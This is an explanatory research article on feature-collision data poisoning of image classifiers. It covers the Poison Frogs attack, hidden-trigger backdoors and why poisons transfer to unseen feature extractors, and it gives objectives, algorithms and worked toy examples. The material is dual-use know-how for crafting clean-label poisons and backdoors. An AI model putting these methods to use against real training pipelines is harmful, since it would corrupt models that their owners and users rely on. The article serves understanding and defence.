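# Feature-space collisions in data poisoning when the victim's feature extractor is unknown

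## What does the attacker control, and what is hidden from them?

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of a machine learning model's training examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model makes a mistake the attacker chose. This is practical because many people train models on data scraped from the web, where anyone can post a photograph, and they collect too much for anyone to check. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 28 industry organisations that feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning.

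In some poisoning attacks, the attacker picks one input, such as a single photograph, and tries to make the model misclassify it while handling other inputs as usual. Feature-collision attacks do this through the network's internal representation of an image.

### Borrowed feature extractors

A neural network that classifies images has two parts. The first and much larger part, the feature extractor, turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The second part, a small classifier, uses the vector to pick a class. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) represents every model as an extractor φ followed by a classifier f. In InceptionV3, a well-known image network, the vector has 2,048 entries. All the vectors an extractor can produce make up its feature space, where images that the network treats as alike lie near each other. The classifier is usually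 linear, so the boundaries between classes in feature space are flat. For each class, it multiplies every entry of the vector by a weight and adds up the results, then picks the class with the highest sum.

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) explains that people use extractors trained by others because training a good one takes a lot of labelled data and computing. Using an existing extractor can also greatly improve accuracy. With only 2,500 training images in ten classes, Schwarzschild and colleagues got about 60% test accuracy when they trained ResNet-18, a common network design, from scratch, and about 80% when they fitted only a linear classifier on top of a ResNet-18 extractor already trained on other images.

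Newer extractors make borrowing even more attractive. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of image networks from Meta that learned from unlabelled pictures and were designed so that one fixed extractor could serve many tasks without further training. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) left the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3 model unchanged and trained only a head of about 2.1 million parameters on chest X-rays. That head had more than one layer, so it was not strictly linear. A fixed extractor also needs to process each image only once. *CanViT* (2026) trained linear classifiers for DINOv3 on stored feature vectors, without reloading the images.

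The security problem is that a public extractor is public for everybody. The attacker can download it too.

### One frog and five ships

An experiment in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) is a good running example. It uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. The victim starts with a feature extractor trained on 48,000 of these photographs, then trains a linear classifier on 500 new ones, 50 from each class. The attacker wants the classifier to label one particular photograph of a frog as a ship, and slightly alters five of the 50 ship photographs to achieve this.

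The target is the frog photograph, which is not in the training set and which the attacker never changes. "Ship" is the poison class, the label the attacker wants the classifier to give the target. Each of the five original ship photographs is a base example, and its altered version is a poison example. The poison budget is five examples, or 1% of the training data. An attack succeeds only if the trained classifier labels the target "ship"; any other wrong label, such as "dog", counts as a failure. The success rate is the share of trials in which the attack succeeds.

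The papers use "target class" in two different senses. Zhu and colleagues use it for the class the attacker wants, here ships. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) use it for the class the target really belongs to. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "poison class", which avoids the confusion.

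The attack is clean-label, meaning every poison example carries the label a human would give it. The five altered ships still look like ships, and whoever labels the data calls them ships. This condition makes the problem hard. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker who controlled the labels could add the frog photograph itself to the training set, marked "ship", and let the classifier memorise it. Without that control, the attacker has to use correctly labelled ships to make the classifier label the frog a ship.

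The perturbation bound is the most the attacker may change any colour value in a ship photograph, as a fraction of the pixel range. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 values. Zhu and colleagues let each value change by up to 0.1, or 25.5 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This bound is rather generous, and Schwarzschild and colleagues found that poison examples made under it could look extremely noisy. They set a bound of 8 steps, about 0.03, for their own tests. Some attacks that their inventors call clean-label therefore fit that term only loosely, because the changes to the images can be visible.

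The attacker also has to get the poison examples into the training set. In the example, five of the fifty ships are poison, which is a tenth of the class. Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at the first 100 Google Images results for "ship" and found that the largest single source supplied nine of them and the next largest supplied six. So the owner of the largest source could almost reach that share, but most people could not.

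The attacker must know the exact target image. In one white-box test by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the basic collision attack succeeded 92% of the time, but the rate fell to 7% when they flipped the target photograph left to right before showing it to the trained model. It is therefore much easier for an attacker to make the model misclassify a particular image file than a physical object, which a camera may capture from any angle.

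### Three attacks that differ from this one

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference document from the US standards institute NIST, gives separate names to three other attacks that are easy to confuse with this one. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the training data alone and alters the frog photograph before the trained model classifies it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a pair of black-framed glasses, and must then get that trigger into the input at test time. In availability poisoning, the attacker wants to degrade the model's overall performance, which its owner can usually notice from its test accuracy.

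The collision attack needs no access to the input at test time and leaves overall accuracy roughly unchanged. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit that email, so it cannot use evasion or backdoor attacks. It can, however, send its own emails to people whose inboxes supply the filter's training data.

### What the attacker may know

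To make a ship resemble the frog in feature space, the attacker needs some idea of what that space is like. The attacker's knowledge of the victim's extractor can range from complete to none.

| What the attacker has | Usual name | What this allows in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The exact extractor, with its weights | White-box | Compute the frog's feature vector and check how near each altered ship comes to it |
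| The architecture, but not the weights | Gray-box | Train networks of the same design and use them as stand-ins |
| The extractor's training data, but not its architecture | Black-box | Train stand-ins of other designs on the same photographs |
| Data of a similar kind | Black-box | Collect other photographs of frogs, ships and so on, and train stand-ins on those |
| Nothing | Black-box | Guess both the design and the data |

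The names in the middle column follow papers on collisions, which classify attackers by what they know about the extractor. Other sources define the terms differently. Shafahi and colleagues assume an attacker who has the extractor's weights but has never seen the victim's training data. Zhu and colleagues call that white-box, but it would be gray-box under the definitions in the NIST document by Vassilev and colleagues. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also counts an attacker who knows part of the training data as gray-box. A black-box attacker in the NIST document may be able to send the model inputs and see its outputs, whereas the one Zhu and colleagues describe cannot.

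Ranking attackers on a single scale of knowledge is a simplification, since an attacker may know the victim's data but not the architecture, or the reverse. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) proposes four separate questions: which features the attacker knows, which learning algorithm they know, which training instances they know, and which features they can modify. The perturbation bound belongs under the last question because it limits what the attacker can do, however much they know.

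I would put more weight on the bottom two rungs than the shared name "black-box" suggests.

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Schwarzschild and colleagues test an attacker who knows nothing about the victim. Zhu and colleagues assume the attacker knows the victim's training distribution well enough to collect a similar dataset. In their hardest test, the attacker's substitute extractors shared no training images with the victim's extractor, but all the images came from CIFAR-10. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' black-box tests with frozen extractors, the attacker did not know the victim's architecture, but the victim's extractor was trained on the same dataset as the attacker's.

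Much of the research deliberately assumes the most knowledgeable kind of attacker, because a defender wants to know the worst case. Xu and colleagues study a white-box attacker for this reason. They add that attacks perform far worse when they rely on stand-in models.

### What the victim does with the data

The attacker's chances also depend on how the victim trains, and there are three main ways.

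With a frozen extractor, the victim trains only the linear classifier. Training doesn't change the feature vectors of the frog or the altered ships, so if a ship collided with the frog in feature space when the attacker made it, it still does afterward.

In end-to-end fine-tuning, the victim starts with a pretrained feature extractor and trains its weights along with the classifier. This changes the feature space during training, which may move the altered ships away from the frog.

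When the victim trains from scratch, the network starts from random weights, so the feature extractor it will learn does not exist yet when the attacker makes the poison examples.

The terminology is confusing here as well, because Cinà and colleagues use "fine-tuning" for the case where the extractor stays frozen, which Zhu and colleagues and Schwarzschild and colleagues call "transfer learning".

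Three kinds of knowledge and three ways of training give nine combinations, and a success rate for one is weak evidence about the others. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested Bullseye Polytope, an attack that arranges several poison examples around the target in feature space, on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned. It succeeded in 85% of trials against a frozen extractor the attacker had, in 8.5% against frozen extractors the attacker had not seen, and in about 2% when the victim trained from scratch. On TinyImageNet, a larger collection with 200 classes, the same three rates were 100%, 10.5% and 44%, so training from scratch was no longer the hardest case, perhaps because the victim in that test used an architecture the attacker knew.

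### The puzzle

Different extractors produce different feature spaces, and Zhu and colleagues note that two images that are close in one space are not necessarily close in another.

As a toy example, suppose images have just two pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Extractor A outputs the first pixel and extractor B outputs the second. The frog is (0.9, 0.2) and the ship is (0.8, 0.8). An attacker who has only extractor A and a perturbation bound of 0.1 raises the ship's first pixel to 0.9. The ship and the frog are now identical to extractor A but still 0.6 apart to extractor B.

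Poison examples can work against extractors other than the one the attacker used, so real extractors must differ less than A and B do. Zhu and colleagues made poison examples on a set of stand-in networks and tested them on frozen extractors of eight designs, two of which were absent from the set. The basic collision attack never exceeded a 50% success rate, but their variant came close to or exceeded 50% in most cases. The attacker had never seen the weights of any of these extractors, so something in the altered ships must have carried over from the attacker's networks to the victim's.

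## How does a poison example collide with a target when the extractor is known?

An attacker who has the victim's extractor can compute the frog's feature vector. The attacker can also compute how any other image's vector would shift if a given pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Shafahi and colleagues use both computations to search for an image that looks like a ship but has nearly the same feature vector as the frog.

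### The objective and the algorithm

Call the target t and the base example b, and write f(x) for the feature vector of an image x. The poison example is the image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so each term is a squared distance. The first term measures how far the candidate image is from the frog in feature space, and it reaches zero when the two collide exactly. The second measures how far the candidate is from the original ship in pixels. Keeping it small keeps the picture looking like a ship, so that a person will label it "ship". The attacker chooses β, which sets how much visible change to accept for a closer collision. The sum doesn't include the victim's other training images, so the attacker doesn't need to see them.

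The algorithm starts with the unaltered ship and repeats two steps.

1. The forward step reduces the feature distance. The attacker computes the gradient of the first term with respect to the pixels and moves the image a short way downhill: x̂ = x − λ∇‖f(x) − f(t)‖², where λ is the step size. Training a network uses the same calculation, but there the weights change and the images stay fixed.
2. The backward step pulls the image toward the ship: new x = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ). This is a weighted average of the image from the forward step and the original ship. If λβ is 0.1, the result is about 91% the first and 9% the second.

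As a toy example, suppose an image has one pixel and the extractor multiplies its brightness by 10. The ship's brightness is 0.5, so its feature is 5, and the frog's feature is 6. With λ = 0.002 and β = 50, the first forward step raises the brightness to 0.54 and the backward step returns it to 0.536. The second round ends at 0.556, and the process settles at 0.58, where the two steps cancel out. The feature is now 5.8. A change of 0.08 in brightness has closed four-fifths of the gap in feature space. (Strictly, the algorithm as published minimises the sum with β/2 in place of β. This hardly matters, since the attacker adjusts β until the picture looks right.)

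### A limit on each pixel

The second term limits the total change to the image but not the change to any one pixel. Schwarzschild and colleagues show an example in which this version of the attack, combined with a faint overlay of the target, made a CIFAR-10 image of a cat unrecognisable.

The alternative is to drop the second term and impose a perturbation bound ε:

minimise ‖f(x) − f(t)‖², with no colour value of x more than ε away from its value in b

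The backward step then becomes clipping, in which the attacker resets any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value after each gradient step. Most later work uses this form. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning poisoned training data, still includes feature collision with a known extractor among its test attacks, at bounds of 8/255, 16/255 and 22/255.

The bounded form is also older than the poisoning attack. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered a "source" image until its internal representation matched that of an unrelated "guide" image, without changing any colour value by more than 10 steps. In tests on 100 random pairs of photographs, Caffenet, an early image network, never gave the altered image the source's label and gave it the guide's label in 95% of cases. However, they attacked a model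 that was already trained and added nothing to its training data.

Experiments by Sabour and colleagues also help explain why such collisions are possible. When they gave Caffenet random weights instead of trained ones, they could still bring the images close together. At a bound of 10 steps, the remaining distance in a late layer averaged 12% of the original in the trained network and 26% in the random one. So the weakness seems to come at least partly from the structure of deep networks rather than from what they learn. It also depends on the networks being nonlinear. When the researchers replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image, the altered images never got closer than about 80% of the original distance.

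The method failed on some low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters unless the bound was loose enough to leave traces of the guide visible. An attacker working with low-resolution images may therefore have to choose between a good collision and a clean-looking picture.

### Why the boundary moves

A classifier trained on clean data would label the altered ship a frog, because its feature vector lies among those of the frogs. But its label in the training set is "ship". With a frozen extractor, training cannot change the feature vector, so it can fit this example only by moving the decision boundary until the altered ship falls on the ship side. The real frog photograph has almost the same feature vector and isn't in the training set, so training does nothing to keep it on the frog side.

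According to Zhu and colleagues, the attack succeeds if the trained classifier gives the poison example the label the attacker wants and the target is closer to the poison example than the margin, which is the poison example's distance from the boundary after training. The target then gets the same label, because every point on the other side of a flat boundary is at least the margin away from the poison example.

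In a two-dimensional example, class A has one training point at (0, 0), class B has one at (4, 0), and the target is at (3.5, 1). The victim uses a maximum-margin classifier, which separates the classes with the straight line that is as far as possible from the nearest training points. Without poison, this line is x = 2, and the target is well inside class B.

Now the attacker adds a poison example at (3.4, 1), labelled A. The closest examples from opposite classes are now the poison example and (4, 0), and the new boundary runs halfway between them, along the line y = 0.6x − 1.72. At x = 3.5 this line has a height of 0.38, so the target, at a height of 1, is above it and in class A. The boundary has rotated by about 59 degrees, but both original examples are still on their correct sides. The target is only 0.1 away from the poison example, well within its margin of 0.58, so the condition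 holds.

Moving the poison example to the left shows how precise the collision has to be.

| Poison example | Distance to target | Margin of poison example | Target's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.4, 1) | 0.10 | 0.58 | A |
| (2.5, 1) | 1.00 | 0.90 | A |
| (2, 1) | 1.50 | 1.12 | B |

In the middle row, the target is farther away than the margin, but the attack still works. The condition guarantees success, but an attack can succeed without it if the target lies in a favourable direction.

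A poison example can be close to the target and still fail, however. Suppose class B has a second training example at (3, 2), and the poison example is back at (3.4, 1). The target is now halfway between the two B examples. Any straight line with both B examples on one side also has the target on that side, so a classifier that fits its training data must put the target in B. The poison example is 0.1 from the target, about eleven times closer than either B example, but the margin has shrunk to 0.04. Zhu and colleagues draw a similar case, in which the attack fails even though the poison examples are the training points nearest to the target.

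An exact collision, with the poison example at (3.5, 1), wouldn't solve this problem because no straight line could then classify all the training examples correctly. The victim's classifier might misclassify the poison example itself. So the attacker needs the classifier to be flexible enough to fit the poison example along with all the others. A linear classifier can be much more flexible in a feature space with thousands of dimensions than in a plane.

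### One poison example among 1,801 images

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish. The victim used InceptionV3 as a frozen extractor and trained a linear classifier on 900 photographs of each animal, plus one poison example. The target was a photograph from a separate test set of 698 dogs and 401 fish. The researchers repeated the procedure, including the training, 1,099 times, once for each possible target.

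The algorithm ran for up to 1,000 rounds, stopping early if the poison example came within 3 units of the target in feature space. The threshold was 3 because that was the smallest distance between any two training images.

The attack succeeded all 1,099 times, and the poisoned classifiers gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Accuracy on the test photographs fell from 99.5% by only 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 points at worst. The success rate was still 100% when a pixel bound of 2 steps replaced the penalty.

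To check the explanation, the researchers compared the boundaries after training with and without the poison example. The angle between them averaged 23 degrees. Most of the rotation happened in the first pass through the training data, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on the victim training for long.

A boundary can turn by 23 degrees and still classify nearly every ordinary photograph correctly because, in a space of 2,048 dimensions, there can be directions along which the ordinary examples barely differ, and tilting the boundary in one of those affects few of them. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove an extreme case in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. If the clean data do not vary at all along the direction of a single poison example, and their average in that direction is zero, a linear model trained with the poison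 behaves exactly like the clean model on ordinary inputs. Their attack is a backdoor that uses an extreme data point rather than a disguised photograph, so the proof doesn't cover feature collisions, but the boundary rotates for a similar reason.

### How much the 100% means

Shafahi and colleagues warn that attackers shouldn't generally expect a 100% success rate. Their classifier had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples. Each example sets one equation that the weights must satisfy, and with more unknowns than equations there is normally a solution whatever the labels are. The feature vectors must also be independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Shafahi and colleagues require only that there be no duplicate images, which is slightly too weak. The classifier was therefore certain to overfit, meaning that it would fit every training example, including the poison,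 so the attack needed only a close enough collision to succeed.

Adding more classes does not necessarily protect the victim. The researchers added 900 photographs of cats, which raised the number of examples to about 2,700, but a three-class classifier has more weights than that, 6,144 (2,048 per class). The attack again succeeded on all 100 randomly chosen targets.

If a victim has many more examples than weights, the classifier may have to misclassify some of them, and misclassifying one strange ship would add little to its total error. The experiment didn't test this, but the possibility suggests that the perfect score depended on a favourable setting. In the standardised tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, which used a known frozen extractor but differed from the experiment in several ways, the same attack succeeded only 22% of the time on CIFAR-10.

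Shafahi and colleagues also compare their 100% success rate with the 57% that an earlier attack achieved on the same dog-versus-fish task. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated how a small change to each pixel of a training image would change the trained model's error on the target, then changed the pixels to increase that error. They repeated this for 100 rounds, retraining the classifier after each one. By altering one training image, they flipped the classifier's prediction on 335 of the 591 test images that the clean model had classified correctly.

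The collision attack is much simpler, since the attacker never has to train the victim's classifier or see its data. But the two percentages were measured under different conditions. Koh and Liang altered one of the existing 1,800 images, whereas the collision attack added a new one. Koh and Liang also allowed only changes small enough to disappear when a computer rounds colours to the usual 256 levels. Shafahi and colleagues describe their bound of 2 steps as consistent with that experiment, but it is considerably looser. Koh and Liang's attack also improved quickly with more altered images, flipping 77% of the targets with two and all but one with ten.

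Koh and Liang noticed the same dependence on overfitting. Their attack tended to push the training image in a direction where the other images varied little, so the model overfitted in that direction. They expected attacks to become harder as the training set grew.

All these results also depend on the extractor staying frozen. When the victim retrains it too, one poison example is no longer enough. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50, each with a faint overlay of the target.

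### Colliding with a hidden trigger

The basic attack works on one image. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) adapts it to work on any image of a chosen class, but the attacker must alter the image at test time.

In the frog and ship example, the attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small patch of coloured squares, and pastes it onto a frog photograph. The attacker then alters a ship until it collides with the patched frog. If s̃ is the patched frog, the objective is the bounded one from before, with s̃ in place of the target:

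minimise ‖f(x) − f(s̃)‖², with no colour value of x more than ε away from its value in b

The attacker adds the altered ship to the training data with the label "ship". It has no visible patch, and the attacker never releases the patched frog. Later, the attacker pastes the patch onto a new frog photograph, and the classifier labels it a ship. Frog photographs without the patch are unaffected. In the older type of backdoor attack, the attacker adds patched frogs to the training data with the label "ship", so anyone who looks at the images can spot the patch and the wrong label.

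One collision with one patched frog would only work for that frog with the patch in that place. To cover a whole class, Saha and colleagues optimise 100 poison examples together. In each round they:

- draw 100 random images of the class they want misclassified and paste the trigger on each at a random position;
- pair each poison example with a nearby patched image in feature space, using each patched image once;
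- take one gradient step that brings every pair closer together, and clip the changes to the bound.

The patched images change every round, so the poison examples move toward the whole cluster rather than any single image. Making 100 poison examples takes about five minutes on one graphics card.

In the main experiment, the victim used AlexNet, an older image network, as a frozen extractor and trained a two-class classifier on 800 clean images of each class. The attacker added 100 poison examples to one class, with a bound of 16 steps. The trigger covered less than 2% of the image. Across ten random pairs of classes, the poisoned classifiers classified about 98% of clean images correctly. On new images with the trigger, their accuracy fell to 44%, compared with 99% for a clean classifier, so the trigger worked a little more than half the time. The results varied across pairs, with a standard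 deviation of 15 percentage points.

A larger trigger helped the attacker much more than a looser pixel bound. Doubling the width of the patch cut accuracy on triggered images from 44% to 12%, though a patch that size can cover part of the object. Doubling the bound to 32 steps only cut accuracy to 42%. Hiding the trigger weakened the attack surprisingly little, since the older attack, with visible patches and wrong labels, also cut accuracy to 42% with the same number of poison examples.

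The attack was harder with more classes. A classifier with 1,000 classes assigned 36% of the triggered images to the class the attacker wanted when there were 400 poison examples, and 63% when there were 1,000.

*DRL-CLBA* (2026) applies the method to speech classifiers, altering recordings of one class until they collide with recordings of another class that contain a trigger. But like the basic attack, the hidden-trigger attack depends on a ready-made extractor. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) reports that it is ineffective against networks trained from scratch, and introduces a method for that case that matches gradients instead of features.

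## Why would a collision carry over to an extractor the attacker has never seen?

A collision often doesn't carry over. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a poison example at (3.4, 1) caused the classifier to put the target at (3.5, 1) in class A. A victim's extractor could give the other images the same coordinates but put the poison example at (1.5, 0.5), far from the target.

The maximum-margin boundary now runs halfway between the poison example and the class B example at (4, 0), along the line y = 5x − 13.5. At the target's height of 1, this line is at x = 2.9, so the target stays in class B. The poison example has pushed the boundary to the right, but its distance from the target is 2.06, which is more than the margin of 1.27.

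The attacker's stand-in model is called a surrogate. This attack looked nearly perfect on the surrogate but could still miss the collision on the victim's extractor. Zhu and colleagues explain such misses as generalisation error. The attacker fits an image to some networks and then needs it to work on another, so the image can fail in the same way that a model that has memorised its training data does badly on new data.

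Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, turn the same idea into a theorem about evasion attacks. Let E(x) be the average loss that an altered image x causes on the attacker's surrogates, and P(x) its average loss over all the models the victim might have trained. The attacker wants a high P but can only compute E. If x is the best image according to E, and x* is the best according to P, then:

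P(x*) − P(x) ≤ 2 × (the largest gap between P and E for any image)

The factor of two arises because x may look better on the surrogates than it is, and x* may look worse. This reasoning doesn't depend on what the attacker is optimising, so it should apply equally to the distance between a poison example and its target.

### Differences that do no harm

Two extractors can produce very different numbers for the same image without hurting the attacker. Suppose the victim's feature vector g(x) is an affine function of the surrogate's vector f(x):

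g(x) = M f(x) + c

The matrix M can rotate, stretch or mix the entries of the vector, and c shifts them. If the poison example and the target have the same vector under f, they also have the same vector under g, so an exact collision survives. (This would be true for any function of f(x), affine or not.)

Some attacks only need the target to be a weighted average of several poison examples in feature space, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In other words, the target must lie in their convex hull. Affine maps preserve this too. If f(t) = Σ wⱼ f(xⱼ), then:

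g(t) = M Σ wⱼ f(xⱼ) + c = Σ wⱼ (M f(xⱼ) + c) = Σ wⱼ g(xⱼ)

The shift c passes through unchanged because the weights sum to one.

In practice, most collisions are near misses. For these, the distance in the victim's feature space has a limit:

‖g(x) − g(t)‖ ≤ σ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖

Here σ is the largest singular value of M, the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. If σ is 3, a miss of 0.1 becomes at most 0.3.

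This doesn't guarantee that the attack still works, because M also changes the margin. If M triples every length, the margin triples too and the attack is unaffected, but uneven scaling can make it fail. Suppose the victim's extractor halves every vertical coordinate. A poison example at (2.5, 1), which succeeded in the original feature space, is still 1.0 away from the target, but its margin falls from 0.90 to 0.79, the boundary tilts, and the target ends up in class B. The closer poison example at (3.4, 1) still works after the same change, so a tighter collision gives the attacker some protection against distortion.

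Some evidence suggests that real extractors differ in these harmless ways. In *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They report that different networks encode the same images as different orthogonal transformations of one shared representation. An orthogonal transformation only rotates or reflects, so it preserves every distance and every margin. If this relationship also held exactly for altered images, poison examples would work equally well on all these networks. The sharp drop that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured for unfamiliar frozen extractors suggests that it doesn't, at least for networks of different designs.

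An attacker creates a feature collision by changing an image's pixels. An attack on the feature vector itself would be much harder to transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of attack on a pair of networks that compute the same outputs from features related by an invertible linear map. Any change to the pixels has the same effect on both networks' outputs. But if the second network's features are a random rotation of the first's, adding the same vector directly to the features of each has an average effect of zero on the second network. With 2,048 features, the typical size of that effect is about 1.8% of the effect on the first.

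Feature-collision attacks are pixel attacks. The attacker uses a feature space to choose the changes but applies them to the image, and the victim's extractor then computes its own feature vector from that image.

Gupta and colleagues also trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Pixel changes that fooled some of the networks worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Changes inserted into a hidden layer transferred much worse, though those in the first layer occasionally did transfer. But these were evasion attacks, so the altered images didn't have to match a particular feature vector.

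### How alike are extractors on ordinary images?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the world, even when the networks differ in design, training data and type of input. If so, collisions should carry over more readily as extractors improve. Recent work has narrowed the hypothesis considerably.

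Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two flaws in the usual measurements of similarity between networks. Wide networks, which produce long feature vectors, can score as similar by chance. Deep networks can too, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Gröger et al. corrected for both flaws by shuffling the data so that the two networks' inputs no longer corresponded and measuring how high the scores went by chance.

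They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares the overall pattern of similarities among the inputs. The correction lowered its correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. A second measure counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both feature spaces, and its correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to neighbour overlap.

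*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The researchers connected all the inputs in each feature space with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models had in common. This overlap also generally grew with the models' capacity, even after the correction. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, agreement fell and the trend flattened.

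Some of the similarity may have little to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports a CKA score of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random weights. It attributes much of the similarity to shared architecture. If image networks behave the same way, an attacker who knows the victim's architecture has an advantage.

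Given the findings on neighbours, a poison example that is the target's nearest neighbour in one space might remain so in another, which would help the attacker. But even the nearest poison example can fail. The guarantee of success depends on distances, and the models agree much less on distances than on neighbours.

A more basic problem is that these studies measured ordinary inputs, while an attacker makes a poison example by searching for pixel changes that have a particular effect on particular networks. The toy extractors A and B, which output the first and second pixel of a two-pixel image, show why this matters. Suppose the two pixels are equally bright in every ordinary photograph. A and B then give identical outputs for every photograph, and any similarity measure gives them a perfect score. Now let the frog be (0.9, 0.9) and the ship (0.8, 0.8). An attacker who has only A raises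 the ship's first pixel to 0.9. A's output now matches the frog's, but B's output is still 0.8.

### How alike are they on collided images?

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) tested collisions directly in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They used two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, identical except for their random starting weights. They altered an image of random noise until the first network gave it almost the same feature vector as a photograph. They then gave both images to the second network and used CKA to measure how similar its vectors were across 1,000 such pairs.

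The experiment also included networks with adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it.

| Training of both networks | Similarity on ordinary images | Similarity on collided images | Worst case | Same label for collided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.97 | 0.56–0.61 | 0.06–0.09 | 35–52% |
| Adversarial | 0.94 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.08–0.10 | 89–90% |

The ranges cover both directions, since a collision found in the first network may carry over to the second better than the reverse. Ordinary networks had near-perfect similarity scores on photographs but only moderate similarity on collided images.

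To find the worst case, the researchers searched for images that collided in one network while lying as far apart as possible in the other. The scores were close to zero even after adversarial training. Many images collide with a given photograph in one network, and some of them are far from it in another. Whether a poison example transfers therefore depends on which of these images the attacker's search happens to find.

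In ordinary networks, the later layers agreed less on collided images than the early layers did. This is bad for the attacker, because the feature vector normally comes from the last layer before the classifier. The residual networks, a family that includes ResNet-18, also agreed more with one another than with networks of other designs.

When only one network had adversarial training, the two networks gave the same label to about 56% of the images that collided in the adversarially trained network, but to only 14% of those that collided in the ordinary one. An adversarially trained surrogate might therefore produce collisions that transfer better. However, such training also makes feature vectors harder to move with small pixel changes, so the attacker might struggle to produce a collision within the perturbation bound.

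These numbers don't translate directly into success rates for poisoning. Nanda and colleagues started from noise and set no pixel bound, whereas a poison example starts as a real image of a ship and stays close to it. These differences could make transfer easier or harder.

### Shared weak directions

To explain why some collisions transfer, Zhu and colleagues rely on research on evasion attacks. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) asked how many independent directions an attacker could push an image in to make a network misclassify it, and how many of those directions also worked on a second network.

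The experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and two fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. An average of 44 such directions fooled the first network, and about 25 of these also fooled the second. Random combinations of directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. When many directions fool each network, some of them are likely to be the same.

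For two convolutional networks, the corresponding figures were 15 directions and about 2. Random combinations still fooled the second network 63% of the time. Most extractors in collision experiments are convolutional, so the smaller overlap is probably the better guide.

The same researchers measured the distance between the decision boundaries of logistic regression, support vector machines (SVMs) and a neural network, using MNIST and DREBIN, a malware-detection dataset of Android apps. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than a typical input was to either. An attacker who pushes an input a little past one boundary is therefore likely to cross the other too.

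This helps evasion more than it helps collisions. In an untargeted evasion attack like these, the attacker only has to cross a boundary, and overshooting makes success on another model more likely. A collision requires landing near a particular point, so an attacker who overshoots misses it. Zhu and colleagues take the shared directions as a sign that small changes can bring a poison example close to the target in several feature spaces at once, if the networks learned from similar data. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it.

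Transfer is not inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although both models were vulnerable to direct attack.

### Aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offer an explanation that covers both evasion and poisoning. The attacker changes an image in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest, which is the direction of the gradient. For a small change of length ε, the victim's loss then rises by about:

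ε × (size of the victim's gradient) × cos θ

θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients point the same way, the attack works as well as if the attacker had the victim's model. At 60 degrees it has half the effect, and at 90 degrees it has none. For poisoning, the relevant loss is the victim model's loss after training on the poisoned data, so the gradient also has to account for how the poison changes the trained model.

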